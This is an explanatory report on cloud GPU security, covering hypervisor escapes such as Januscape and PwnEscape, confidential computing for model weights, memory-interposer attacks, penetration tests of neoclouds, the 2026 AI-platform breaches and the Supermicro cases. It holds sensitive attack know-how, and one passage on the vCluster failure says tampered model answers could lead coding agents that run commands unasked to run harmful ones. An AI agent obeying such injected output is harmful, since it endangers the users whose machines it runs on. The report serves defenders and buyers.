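Januscape, published in July, is a 16-year-old bug in KVM that can be exploited on both Intel and AMD processors. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that the faulty code handles an older method of memory management that most virtual machines never use. The code runs again under nested virtualization, in which a customer runs virtual machines inside a rented one. An attacker needs nested virtualization and administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and cloud customers normally have those rights, according to the University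 of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reports a later KVM flaw, CVE-2026-99312, that lets a customer on an AMD server read and change other virtual machines' memory. The article recommended turning off nested virtualization until fixed kernels were available.

PwnEscape, a Linux flaw published in October, is in the host's ordinary network code. A virtual machine sending a packet through a software network device can ask the host to calculate the packet's checksum. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found that a virtual machine could use this to change part of a packet that the host had already checked. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the team used the flaw to take full control of a host running Firecracker, Amazon's small open-source program for running virtual machines on KVM. They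 had turned off the jailer, an extra protective layer that production systems should use.

Yibelo found the bug in a contest run by the web-hosting company Vercel, which confirmed a leak of host memory on its production servers. The team took full control only of its own laboratory machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. Finding the bug took three days and less than $700 in requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, although people directed the work and checked the results. Cloud providers can probably expect more discoveries like this.

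AWS said PwnEscape didn't affect its EC2, Lambda or Fargate services. This fits Nitro's design, at least for EC2, because the Nitro Hypervisor has no networking code. But Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* (2026) notes that Vercel runs its own KVM and Firecracker on bare-metal servers from AWS. Those servers have Nitro Cards, which don't protect a hypervisor the customer installs. A company that rents bare metal from AWS and divides it among its own users therefore has the same problem as a neocloud.

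### What this means for Nebius and Crusoe

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that Nebius' virtual machines run on KVM and QEMU, the pair that VMScape targets. Crusoe uses Cloud Hypervisor in place of QEMU, which does similar work with less code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security study of such programs, records CVE-2026-45782 as the first published flaw in Cloud Hypervisor that could lead to an escape from a virtual machine. The bug lets a virtual machine write to memory that the virtual disk code has already released, which an attacker could turn into a full escape, according to the official notice. Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust, which prevents most but not all errors of this kind.

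Crusoe also offers nested virtualization, the feature that Januscape needs. In *FAQ*, a Crusoe help page, Gee explains how customers can use it but not whether Crusoe has patched its hosts. It's also unclear whether Crusoe or Nebius connects virtual machines to the ordinary network through the software device that PwnEscape exploits. If they instead give each virtual machine a virtual function of a network card, the vulnerable code doesn't handle its packets.

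Many GPU customers rent all eight GPUs in a server, so an attacker who escapes a virtual machine may find no other customer to attack. They would still control the host, as a bare-metal customer does from the start. A cloud that rents out virtual machines therefore needs the bare-metal protections too, such as locking the DPU and disabling KCS.

A neocloud can get much of the software protection without designing hardware. The Linux fixes are free, and Linux already has some features for hiding guest memory from the hypervisor. AWS and Google have done more, but maintaining a modified hypervisor requires specialists. Operators also have to restart servers to install most kernel fixes. After PwnEscape, one European hosting company, Netcup, started rebooting its servers, while another, Hetzner, installed a temporary filter. Restarts are harder for a GPU cloud, because restarting one server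 can interrupt a training run across hundreds of them.

Hertogh and colleagues tested AWS and Google with permission and say other providers could also be at risk. They argue that companies with closed security policies probably put customers in more danger than AWS and Google, which let them publish. No equivalent test of Nebius or Crusoe has been published, so the results don't show that Google's isolation is worse than theirs.

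### How a confidential GPU receives the weights

Confidential computing takes the hypervisor out of the set of things a tenant has to trust. It is also the main protection against the operator that a neocloud can buy, since it comes with standard Intel, AMD and NVIDIA parts. For model weights, it works as a chain:

1. The operator starts a virtual machine with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP turned on. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and records a fingerprint of the code that the machine started with.
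2. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The GPU proves its identity and reports its firmware and whether confidential mode is on. In this mode, it blocks the host from reading its memory.
3. The virtual machine creates a new key pair. It asks the CPU to sign a report containing the public key, the fingerprint and a random number from the tenant's checking service.
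4. The checking service verifies the signatures on the CPU and GPU reports and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
5. If everything matches, a key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. It then encrypts them again for the trip across PCIe, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

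NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses KVM and QEMU from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, with checking and key services from the security company Fortanix. An attacker who escaped from another virtual machine on this server would see the tenant's weights only in encrypted form.

The chain protects the weights from the operator only if the operator doesn't run the checking and key services, since a dishonest administrator could otherwise approve the wrong machine. The CPU's report also has to cover the software that checks the GPU, or an attacker could pass on a genuine report from a different GPU. An intruder who breaks into the tenant's virtual machine is inside the protected area and can read the weights.

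Of the two current GPU generations, only Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and both probably leave the weights unencrypted in GPU memory (HBM). In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack would extend confidential computing across the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, and called it the first rack-scale product to do so. By that account, the GB200 and GB300 racks that hyperscalers and neoclouds have been buying don't offer the same protection for a whole rack. The announcement is not a test of the product, and it leaves unclear whether Rubin encrypts data in HBM.

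### How much speed it costs

The slowdown from confidential mode depends mainly on how much data moves on or off the GPU. When a model answers a question on one GPU, the weights are already in place, and only the text of the question and answer crosses PCIe. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured 4 to 8 percent lower throughput on H100 GPUs in confidential mode, less than the 10 to 20 percent that Jain and colleagues estimate. The gap shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. Loading the model slows down more because every byte of the weights must be encrypted, but a service does this only when it starts.

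Confidential computing slows training much more when the work is spread across several GPUs. In every training step, each GPU computes its own corrections to the model, and the GPUs then exchange these and add them up. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown when each GPU has to encrypt and authenticate everything it sends to another. With four GPUs, a training step took 8 times as long on average as it did without these protections, and 41.6 times as long for the worst model. Slowdowns this large make the method impractical for training large models.

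Blackwell's encrypted NVLink is meant to fix this by encrypting in hardware. NVIDIA claims nearly the same throughput with encryption as without it. That claim is plausible for GPUs in one server, but a large training run also sends data between servers through network cards. Its speed depends on whether those cards can encrypt at full rate and whether the confidential virtual machine can let them read GPU memory directly. A buyer should therefore measure a real training job on the exact cluster rather than rely on single-GPU results.

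### Attacks by the host and by people in the building

A malicious operator can attack a confidential virtual machine from the hypervisor without touching the hardware. Researchers have used deliberately mistimed interrupts against protected machines (Heckler, 2024), stepped through their instructions one at a time (TDXploit, 2025, on Intel TDX) and fed chosen data to AMD's memory encryption (Heracles, 2025). Chip makers can usually fix such flaws with updates.

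AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that lets a host administrator change the CPU's configuration and corrupt a protected virtual machine. AMD rated its severity low, at 3.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host. However, SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from host administrators. AMD sends the fix to server manufacturers, which release it as a firmware update for each model. A neocloud with OEM servers has to wait for that update, and its customers should set their attestation service to reject older firmware.

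Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, researchers published three that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and the motherboard. WireTap and Battering RAM work on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the interposer records the encrypted data as it passes. Server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, which avoids storing extra information for each block. An observer can use this repetition to work out secrets without breaking the encryption. The parts for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, though the attacker also needs skill, control of the server's software and time alone with the machine.

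The most valuable secrets are the CPU's attestation keys. An attacker who obtains one can sign a false report that an ordinary machine is protected. The customer's verification service would approve the report, and the key service would send the decryption key for the model weights. TEE.fail showed that forged CPU evidence also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the GPU relies on the CPU to protect the virtual machine that talks to it. An attacker could physically attack their own server and use the stolen key against a customer elsewhere, if that customer accepts any genuine CPU.

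Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. NVIDIA promises protection against devices on the memory bus but relies on Intel or AMD to provide it for the host's memory, so that promise has a gap. HBM is less exposed to this method because it sits inside the GPU's package, where there is no socket for an interposer.

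A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from servers that the cloud has registered. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a stronger form of this, which would give customers evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre and not in someone's laboratory. The protection would then depend partly on the cloud's control of its buildings again, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who works there as a technician. A neocloud that rents space in another company's data centre would have to vouch for that company's staff too.

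### Who offers it

By 2025, Azure and Google Cloud both rented out confidential virtual machines with a single H100 GPU. Azure's used AMD's SEV-SNP and Google's used Intel's TDX. An H100 has less than 100 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for many open models but not the largest ones. No cloud offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode at the time. Customers who want confidential computing should ask about the exact server type, because ordinary virtual machines with the same GPU don't have this protection.

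AWS argues that the Nitro System itself provides confidential computing, because it keeps both other customers and AWS staff out of a virtual machine's memory. In slides from a 2026 industry meeting on confidential computing, AWS says that no system or person has a way to read that memory. The attack by Hertogh and colleagues supports the claim about other customers. For staff, the evidence is AWS's own documents and NCC Group's review of the design, and customers have to trust AWS as the maker of the hardware. With TDX or SEV-SNP, customers trust Intel or AMD instead and can check a report that the cloud company didn't sign. This separation has some value even if AWS's engineering is better, because the company that promises not to read the memory isn't the one that provides the proof.

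It is unclear whether CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe or Nebius sold confidential GPU servers as a standard product in late 2026. Many of their servers contain CPUs and GPUs that support confidential computing, but the operator has to turn the features on in the boot firmware, keep that firmware up to date and support the software. QEMU is the best-supported hypervisor for NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing, according to Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines. Nebius already uses QEMU, but Crusoe would probably have to add it or do more of the engineering itself.

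On bare metal, a tenant could run a confidential virtual machine under its own hypervisor if the operator has enabled the CPU's confidential computing features. An administrator who got in through the BMC would then find the memory encrypted. The tenant, rather than the neocloud, would have to set this up, including keeping the decryption key elsewhere and releasing it only after checking the CPU and GPU attestation reports.

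## Neoclouds in operation: outside tests, customers and breaches

Hertogh and colleagues could attack AWS and Google because both companies allowed it. Among outsiders, SemiAnalysis has the most similar access to neoclouds, because they lend it clusters to rate. Its earlier ratings included only basic security checks, mostly of software versions. From April to July 2026, its analysts also tried to reach other customers' data from the borrowed clusters. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports in-depth tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers.

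The testers looked for outdated software and careless settings rather than new flaws. They used AI models to help turn public descriptions of known flaws into working attacks. Some of the descriptions were more than three years old.

On some clusters they could see information about other customers, such as server and project names. On others they broke out of a virtual machine or a container, a package that separates a program from its neighbours but shares the host's operating system. They could also read other customers' data, including traffic to AI models that serve the public. At one provider they combined several weaknesses to run their own code in another tenant's environment. They controlled that second tenant too, so the attack didn't touch a real customer.

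The exposed customers included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies. The testers immediately told the provider about the agency's exposure. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the fix. Nanos and colleagues don't report reading anyone's model weights, but an attacker who can run code in a tenant's environment can usually read the files there, including weights.

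### How much weight the tests can bear

Despite the title, the article gives no count of how many providers had each weakness. It also withholds the names of nearly all the providers that failed, which is normal in security research and protects customers. The tests are therefore evidence about neoclouds in general, and readers can't tell whether CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe or Nebius had any of the serious problems.

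The borrowed clusters may also differ from the ones customers use. Before its November 2025 ratings, SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria and found that some rushed to change their services, including by patching serious flaws they had just learned about. Such changes would make providers look better than they are. In 2026, one provider said a setting was missing because it had hurried to hand over a cluster that wasn't ready for customers, which would make it look worse than it is.

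SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry it rates, and only paying subscribers can read the end of the August article, which covers the consequences for chip makers. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) says that clients' payments have no connection with the ratings. But providers use good ratings as advertising. CoreWeave issued a press release about its second top rating that quoted SemiAnalysis's founder congratulating the company.

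Customers can check some of SemiAnalysis's results themselves with a free tool the firm has published, which compares the software on a cluster with the oldest versions that are still safe. The tool can only test what a customer can see, so it would miss most of the problems in a provider's own management systems.

### Hyperscalers in the same tests

SemiAnalysis rates AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on the same scale as neoclouds. In November 2025 CoreWeave was the only provider in the top tier, Platinum. Nebius, Crusoe and Azure were in Gold, and Google, AWS and Lambda were in Silver. Crusoe's higher tier doesn't mean that it protects customers better than AWS does. Security is one of ten criteria, alongside price, availability and ease of use, and in that edition it covered only certificates, the separation of customers on the network between GPUs, and driver and firmware updates.

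By June 2026 SemiAnalysis was testing every provider again for the next edition, according to its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. The August article, a preview of that edition, names Azure and CoreWeave in a comparison of software versions. Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the safe minimum in both environments the testers tried, and CoreWeave's apparently wasn't. Azure's programs for running containers passed in one of them. In another comparison, Azure passed four checks that an unnamed Bronze provider failed.

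These comparisons are too narrow to rank the companies. A GPU driver normally runs inside the customer's virtual machine, where Azure Boost and Cerberus have no role, so the result isn't evidence about Microsoft's hardware. Nanos and colleagues give no results for AWS or Google and don't say whether they tried the deeper attacks on any hyperscaler.

Outsiders have more reason to look for flaws at some hyperscalers, because Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious reports. The testers knew of only one neocloud, Together AI, that pays for reports. Most of the others only publish a contact address. Dell and Supermicro don't pay for reports about their servers either.

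### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the failures by how a DPU in zero-trust mode, or a custom card like AWS's Nitro, would have affected them. The sorting is inferred from how the hardware works, because the testers didn't repeat their attacks on better-protected servers.

| Failure | Better hardware | Why |
|---|---|---|
| BlueField card left in its default mode | Would have stopped it | Zero-trust mode closes the tenant's route to the card |
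| No separate networks for customers on the ordinary network | Would have stopped it, if programmed | The card can drop traffic from other customers' networks |
| Customers able to reach the network underneath the storage system | Would have stopped it, if programmed | Same |
| Open BMC network | Would have limited it | Nitro keeps BMCs on a private network; a DPU can block only traffic that passes through it |
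| Wrong or missing InfiniBand keys | Would have limited it | Newer hardware keeps tenants from changing the settings but can't correct the operator's |
| Escape from a container or virtual machine on a shared server | Would have limited it | The card still restricts the network, but neighbours on the server are exposed |
| Old software and a Kubernetes system shared between customers | Little or no effect | The attack used the provider's own management software |
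| One monitoring key for all customers' data | No effect | The key was valid |
| Wrong permissions on storage | No effect | The storage servers granted the access |
| One provider login with full control of every server | No effect | The login was genuine |

### Failures that a locked card would have stopped

The BlueField failure is the clearest case for configuring hardware better. Buying hardware wouldn't have helped, because the provider already owned the card. The testers found the RShim channel open on at least one server, as it is in the card's default mode. They checked only a handful of providers for the problem, so it could be common or rare.

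An intruder who changed the card's software could also remain on the card after the provider reinstalled the server for the next customer. Nanos and colleagues therefore recommend that providers lock the card and also reinstall its operating system and firmware between customers. They don't say which neoclouds already do this.

A provider's failure to separate its customers' networks is a weaker argument for DPUs, because an ordinary switch can also keep each customer's traffic separate if someone configures it. A provider that forgot to set up separate networks on its switches might have forgotten to set them up on its DPUs. A card does more good at AWS, which writes the software once and installs it on every server, than at a neocloud where engineers set up each cluster by hand.

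### Failures that it would have limited

Both InfiniBand failures came from the partition keys that keep customers apart on the network between GPUs. One provider put the testers' servers in their own partition but also left the default partition on. One standard command listed 532 servers and other endpoints, whose names revealed other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider.

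A second provider had put the testers' servers in two partitions, their own and a default one containing every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but a basic connection test between their own four servers failed. The provider hadn't set InfiniBand's separate management key either.

The problem predates these tests. SemiAnalysis was already asking providers about partition keys for its November 2025 ratings. In a test finished that month, it could see other customers' endpoints on one provider's network, and it published this finding in an update to the ratings, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026). The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften the sentence, and said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the date of the test.

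A locked BlueField-3 would not have helped here, because it doesn't control the InfiniBand cards. NVIDIA's Astra stops tenants from changing the fast network cards' settings, but it wouldn't have helped either, because these tenants hadn't changed anything. The operator had written the wrong list of partitions, and the cards would still have enforced it with Astra. Microsoft's GB300 servers also use InfiniBand, so its engineers have to set the partition keys correctly too.

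The container escapes used NVIDIAscape, a 2025 flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. A customer can put a file in a container image that this software then loads with full administrator rights outside the container. The testers used a harmless file and gained control of the host at several providers, even though NVIDIA had long since released a fix. In those cases the "host" was a virtual machine, and the testers didn't try to break out of it. The virtual machine was a second barrier, enforced by software, and it contained the escape without a card.

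When containers from different customers share a machine, an offload card does not protect those customers from one another, just as it does not protect neighbours after an escape from a virtual machine. Confidential computing would help if each customer had a separate confidential virtual machine, but not if the provider put all the containers into the same one.

### Failures that it would not have touched

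The most serious failure let the testers run code as another tenant, and it didn't depend on a weakness in the server's hardware. The provider used vCluster, a program that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes system. vCluster's documentation recommends giving each customer separate servers, but this provider's customers shared them. Much of the software was more than two years out of date, the rules that should have blocked traffic between customers didn't work, and the program that controls containers on each server was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible routes to other customers' credentials and built one of the attacks in an afternoon.

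A firewall on a DPU could have closed the route from the internet, but the other customers were already on the same servers. One of them was a well-known company that sells access to open AI models, so an attacker could have read its users' requests and might also have changed the answers. Many programmers now let AI agents run commands without asking first, so a false answer could have led an agent to run harmful commands on a programmer's machine. The provider took a few months to fix the problems, mainly by updating vCluster and following its documentation.

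The intelligence agency's exposure came from a single database key. One provider showed customers the state of their servers on a Grafana dashboard, which used the key to read from a database shared by all customers. Only the dashboard restricted customers to their own data, so anyone who used the key to query the database directly could get every customer's logs and measurements. These revealed project names, how busy the GPUs were and how the provider's firewalls were performing. They could help a spy plan an attack, but they didn't include model weights.

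If a storage server gives a file to the wrong customer, the network card carries it like any other file. Customers can protect their weights against this by encrypting them and keeping the key elsewhere. On one cluster, the provider had a single login key with full control of every server, so anyone who stole it could read the weights wherever they were unencrypted.

Most of the failures that exposed data rather than names therefore came from the provider's software and habits. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested tracked security notices automatically, and the others mostly updated their software once a month or less often. Nanos and colleagues recommend joining NVIDIA's early-warning programme, which tells members about flaws before the public hears of them and costs far less than designing a chip.

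### What large customers accept

Some customers deal with these weaknesses by sharing as little as possible. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI labs rent bare-metal clusters, insist that the provider treat no user or machine as trusted by default, and generally give the provider's staff read-only access. A lab that rents whole clusters has no neighbours on its servers, but it still depends on the provider's BMCs, storage and management network.

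In November 2026 a co-founder of Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, said that only one of the neoclouds he had looked at separated its customers well enough for him to consider it. This is one buyer's opinion, and Databricks needs stronger separation than a lab with a cluster to itself because it handles many businesses' data at once. But his opinion agrees with the tests, and unlike SemiAnalysis he was judging the clouds as a possible customer.

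### The breaches of October and November 2026

Attackers broke into a series of AI companies that autumn. Read and McCarthy (2026), of the security company Wiz, listed nine in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) put the count at 14 or more by early November. Most of these companies sell tools for building and running AI software, and are not neoclouds. Social media posts also reported an attack on RunPod, which rents out GPUs, but nobody had confirmed it.

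Lightning AI, whose platform developers use to train and run models, is on the list with an incident dated 15 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, Wiz found that the attackers in these cases were looking for passwords and access keys that customers had stored in the platforms' settings. Wiz didn't find one flaw common to all the breaches, and several investigations were still open. The pattern doesn't suggest that hardware played a part at Lightning AI, but the exact cause of that incident remains unclear.

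A stolen key works whatever security hardware a server has. Wiz traced one to a customer of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, where attackers made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Attackers used another key to make about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Together the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices. NVIDIA also had to replace login keys for its customers' virtual machines after intruders spent 16 days in its Brev service.

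The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, matters more for model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day they used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the stolen material included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The weights were probably stolen in this breach, because after a separate intrusion on 6 October Fireworks had found no sign that anyone had reached its models.

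Greig doesn't name the cloud provider, and it isn't clear how the criminals got from the provider to the machines. If they read the machines' memory or disks from the host, confidential computing and encrypted disks could have protected the weights. If they took over the account that controls the machines, they could have logged in like Fireworks' own engineers, and neither protection would have helped.

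NEAR AI, another company that runs models for customers, was using confidential computing when an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and could run code on one server. On 8 November the attacker could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it. Attestation probably wouldn't have detected the attack either, since the server had started with the genuine program. NEAR AI didn't report any theft of weights, but SGLang has to load a model's weights to run it, so an attacker who controls SGLang may be able to copy them.

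## Court records and disputed reports: Supermicro

The intruders at Fireworks AI and the other companies got in through software and stolen credentials. A neocloud also has to trust whoever built its servers, and Supermicro, which supplies Lambda and works with Crusoe, has faced two different accusations. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden chips on Supermicro's motherboards before they reached American customers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged the company's co-founder with helping to send AI servers to China. The criminal case is about genuine servers allegedly sent to forbidden buyers, so it doesn't support Bloomberg's report of tampering.

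### Bloomberg's report of hidden chips

Meyer (2018), in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, summarized Bloomberg's claims on the day they appeared. The Chinese military had allegedly added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture in China, disguised as signal conditioning couplers, an ordinary component. Security testers reportedly first found them in servers at Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that the chips could alter a server's operating system and let spies take over the machine remotely. Bloomberg also reported that Apple found such chips in 2015 and that Amazon found altered boards in its Chinese data centres. It said it had interviewed 17 people, including six current and former senior national security officials, two people at AWS and three at Apple.

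An implant like this is possible in principle. Google treats a device hidden between the boot flash and the processor as a threat to its own servers, and such a device could take over a machine by altering the BMC's firmware. But according to Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, security experts immediately disputed the technical details of Bloomberg's story, and one of its few named sources disavowed it.

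Amazon denied that it knew about malicious chips when it bought Elemental, and denied finding modified boards in China. Apple said it had never found any such chips, and Supermicro said it knew of no investigation. SecurityWeek reported that government agencies in the US and the UK denied investigating such incidents. Bloomberg stood by its story.

Supermicro (2021) collected what American officials had said in 2018. Kirstjen Nielsen, then the homeland security secretary, said her department had no evidence to support the article. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation, and the NSA called itself "befuddled". Supermicro chose these statements, but the speakers made them publicly and under their own names, unlike nearly all of Bloomberg's sources.

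The denials by Amazon and Apple are stronger evidence than the officials' statements, because an official can truthfully report seeing no evidence while another agency investigates in secret. Amazon and Apple denied finding specific objects on their premises, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". For Bloomberg to be right, both companies would have had to make false public statements about something that a fair number of their staff knew.

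### The 2021 follow-up

In February 2021 Bloomberg wrote in a second article that its first report "only captured part of a larger chain of events". It described secret US counterintelligence investigations into Supermicro but couldn't say whether or how they had ended. It offered no new evidence for its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the two companies only to note that they had asked for retractions.

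Hackett found that the new article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. He thought the best criticism came from Matt Tait, a security specialist at the University of Texas, who argued that a claim this large, with so many blunt denials, needed documents to support it. The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident had happened. Supermicro said that neither the government nor any customer had contacted it about the alleged investigations.

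Supermicro's reply concedes two smaller points. An Intel employee had once raised a concern, which Supermicro couldn't verify but acted on anyway. Supermicro had also replaced the update site that Bloomberg mentioned with one that uses HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, which implies that the old site didn't use it. That would have been a much more ordinary weakness than a hidden chip. Someone who could alter a customer's internet traffic could have swapped the firmware file during the download, and only a signature check on the server would have stopped it. Researchers have since bypassed that check on Supermicro's BMCs.

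### What Supermicro's audit could have found

Supermicro (2018) told customers in a December letter that an outside investigations firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" on its boards. The firm tested a sample that included the type of board in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards. The letter does not name the firm or give the number of boards tested.

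The number matters because sampling usually catches widespread tampering but can easily miss a few altered boards. If spies had altered 5 boards in a batch of 1,000 and testers picked 50 at random, the testers would have had about a 23 percent chance of picking at least one altered board. Spies who wanted to reach particular customers would have had good reason to alter only a few. The audit is therefore decent evidence that Supermicro wasn't shipping implants in bulk, but weak evidence that any single customer's delivery was clean.

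Supermicro's routine factory checks should be better at this, because they cover every board. The company says it tests each layer of each board, repeatedly compares boards with their design, and keeps its own staff at its assembly contractors. It also says no employee, team or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete board design. These are the company's own claims, and a factory check can't find a chip added after the board leaves the factory.

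Nobody had shown one of the alleged chips in public by February 2021, as Hackett pointed out, and none is known to have surfaced since. CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in an online reference on cyber law, records that Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China anyway and that at least some US agencies kept buying its products, reportedly for unclassified uses.

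The story is unproven, and the parts about Amazon and Apple are probably wrong. It gives a neocloud no good reason to think that a GPU server made today contains a hidden chip. But doubts about the story don't show that such an implant is impossible or that a buyer would notice one.

### The indictment of March 2026

Prosecutors unsealed the smuggling case on 19 March 2026. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro confirmed the same day that the three defendants were associated with it. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

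The US requires a licence to export servers with advanced AI chips to China, and nobody involved had one. According to the indictment, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order GPU servers from Supermicro as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, through Taiwan to Company-1.
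3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records so that Supermicro would approve the orders internally.
5. When inspectors were due, the defendants put dummy servers where the real ones should have been.

Company-1's purchases at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. Press reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled servers, but the only diverted amount prosecutors specify is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Company-1 accounted for about 5% of what Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

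The dummies were non-working copies of Supermicro's servers, and prosecutors say there were thousands of them. The defendants allegedly put some in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, and later used some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker as they allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them between boxes and dummies.

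Each defendant faced three conspiracy charges. The charge of conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the charges of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

### Where the cases stand

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He has left the board. Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The judge postponed it after Liaw's lawyer revealed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro and argued that the documents might help Liaw's defence.

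Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). His plea covers four counts, one more than the original indictment. The Russian trade site ServerNews identifies the added count as obstruction of justice. That fits the alleged staging for the government's inspectors, although neither account specifies which acts he admitted. Chang hasn't appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part.

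Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its own policies. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company disciplined or dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development. Gerut notes that it gave few details of the findings, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has also demanded documents.

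In a separate case in Taiwan, Supermicro acknowledged that authorities had detained four people who worked for it but denied that its office had been raided, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026) and ServerNews. On 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung announced indictments over Supermicro servers with NVIDIA chips. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight defendants. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, adds a ninth, whom prosecutors accuse of siphoning money from a distributor.

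The group allegedly forged paperwork to show that 130 B300 servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four left Taiwan through China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, and customs officers stopped the other 56. At the usual eight GPUs per server, the 74 would contain about 590 GPUs. The defendants include two Supermicro employees and one from NVIDIA's Taiwan operation, so a buyer can't avoid this kind of problem just by choosing a different server manufacturer.

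### Labels, audits and keys

None of this is evidence that anyone tampered with a server. The buyers in China wanted working machines, and the alleged smugglers had no reason to alter them. Stan makes the same point about the Taiwanese case, in which prosecutors allege no hacking or counterfeit hardware.

Inspectors can't rely on labels to identify servers, because labels can be moved with a hair dryer. If the allegations are true, paperwork checks also failed repeatedly. In 2024 a board member reviewed 11 of Supermicro's export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was already running. Prosecutors don't say whether the dummies fooled the auditors in August 2025, but the defendants allegedly reused some of them for the later government inspection, which suggests that the audit hadn't exposed them.

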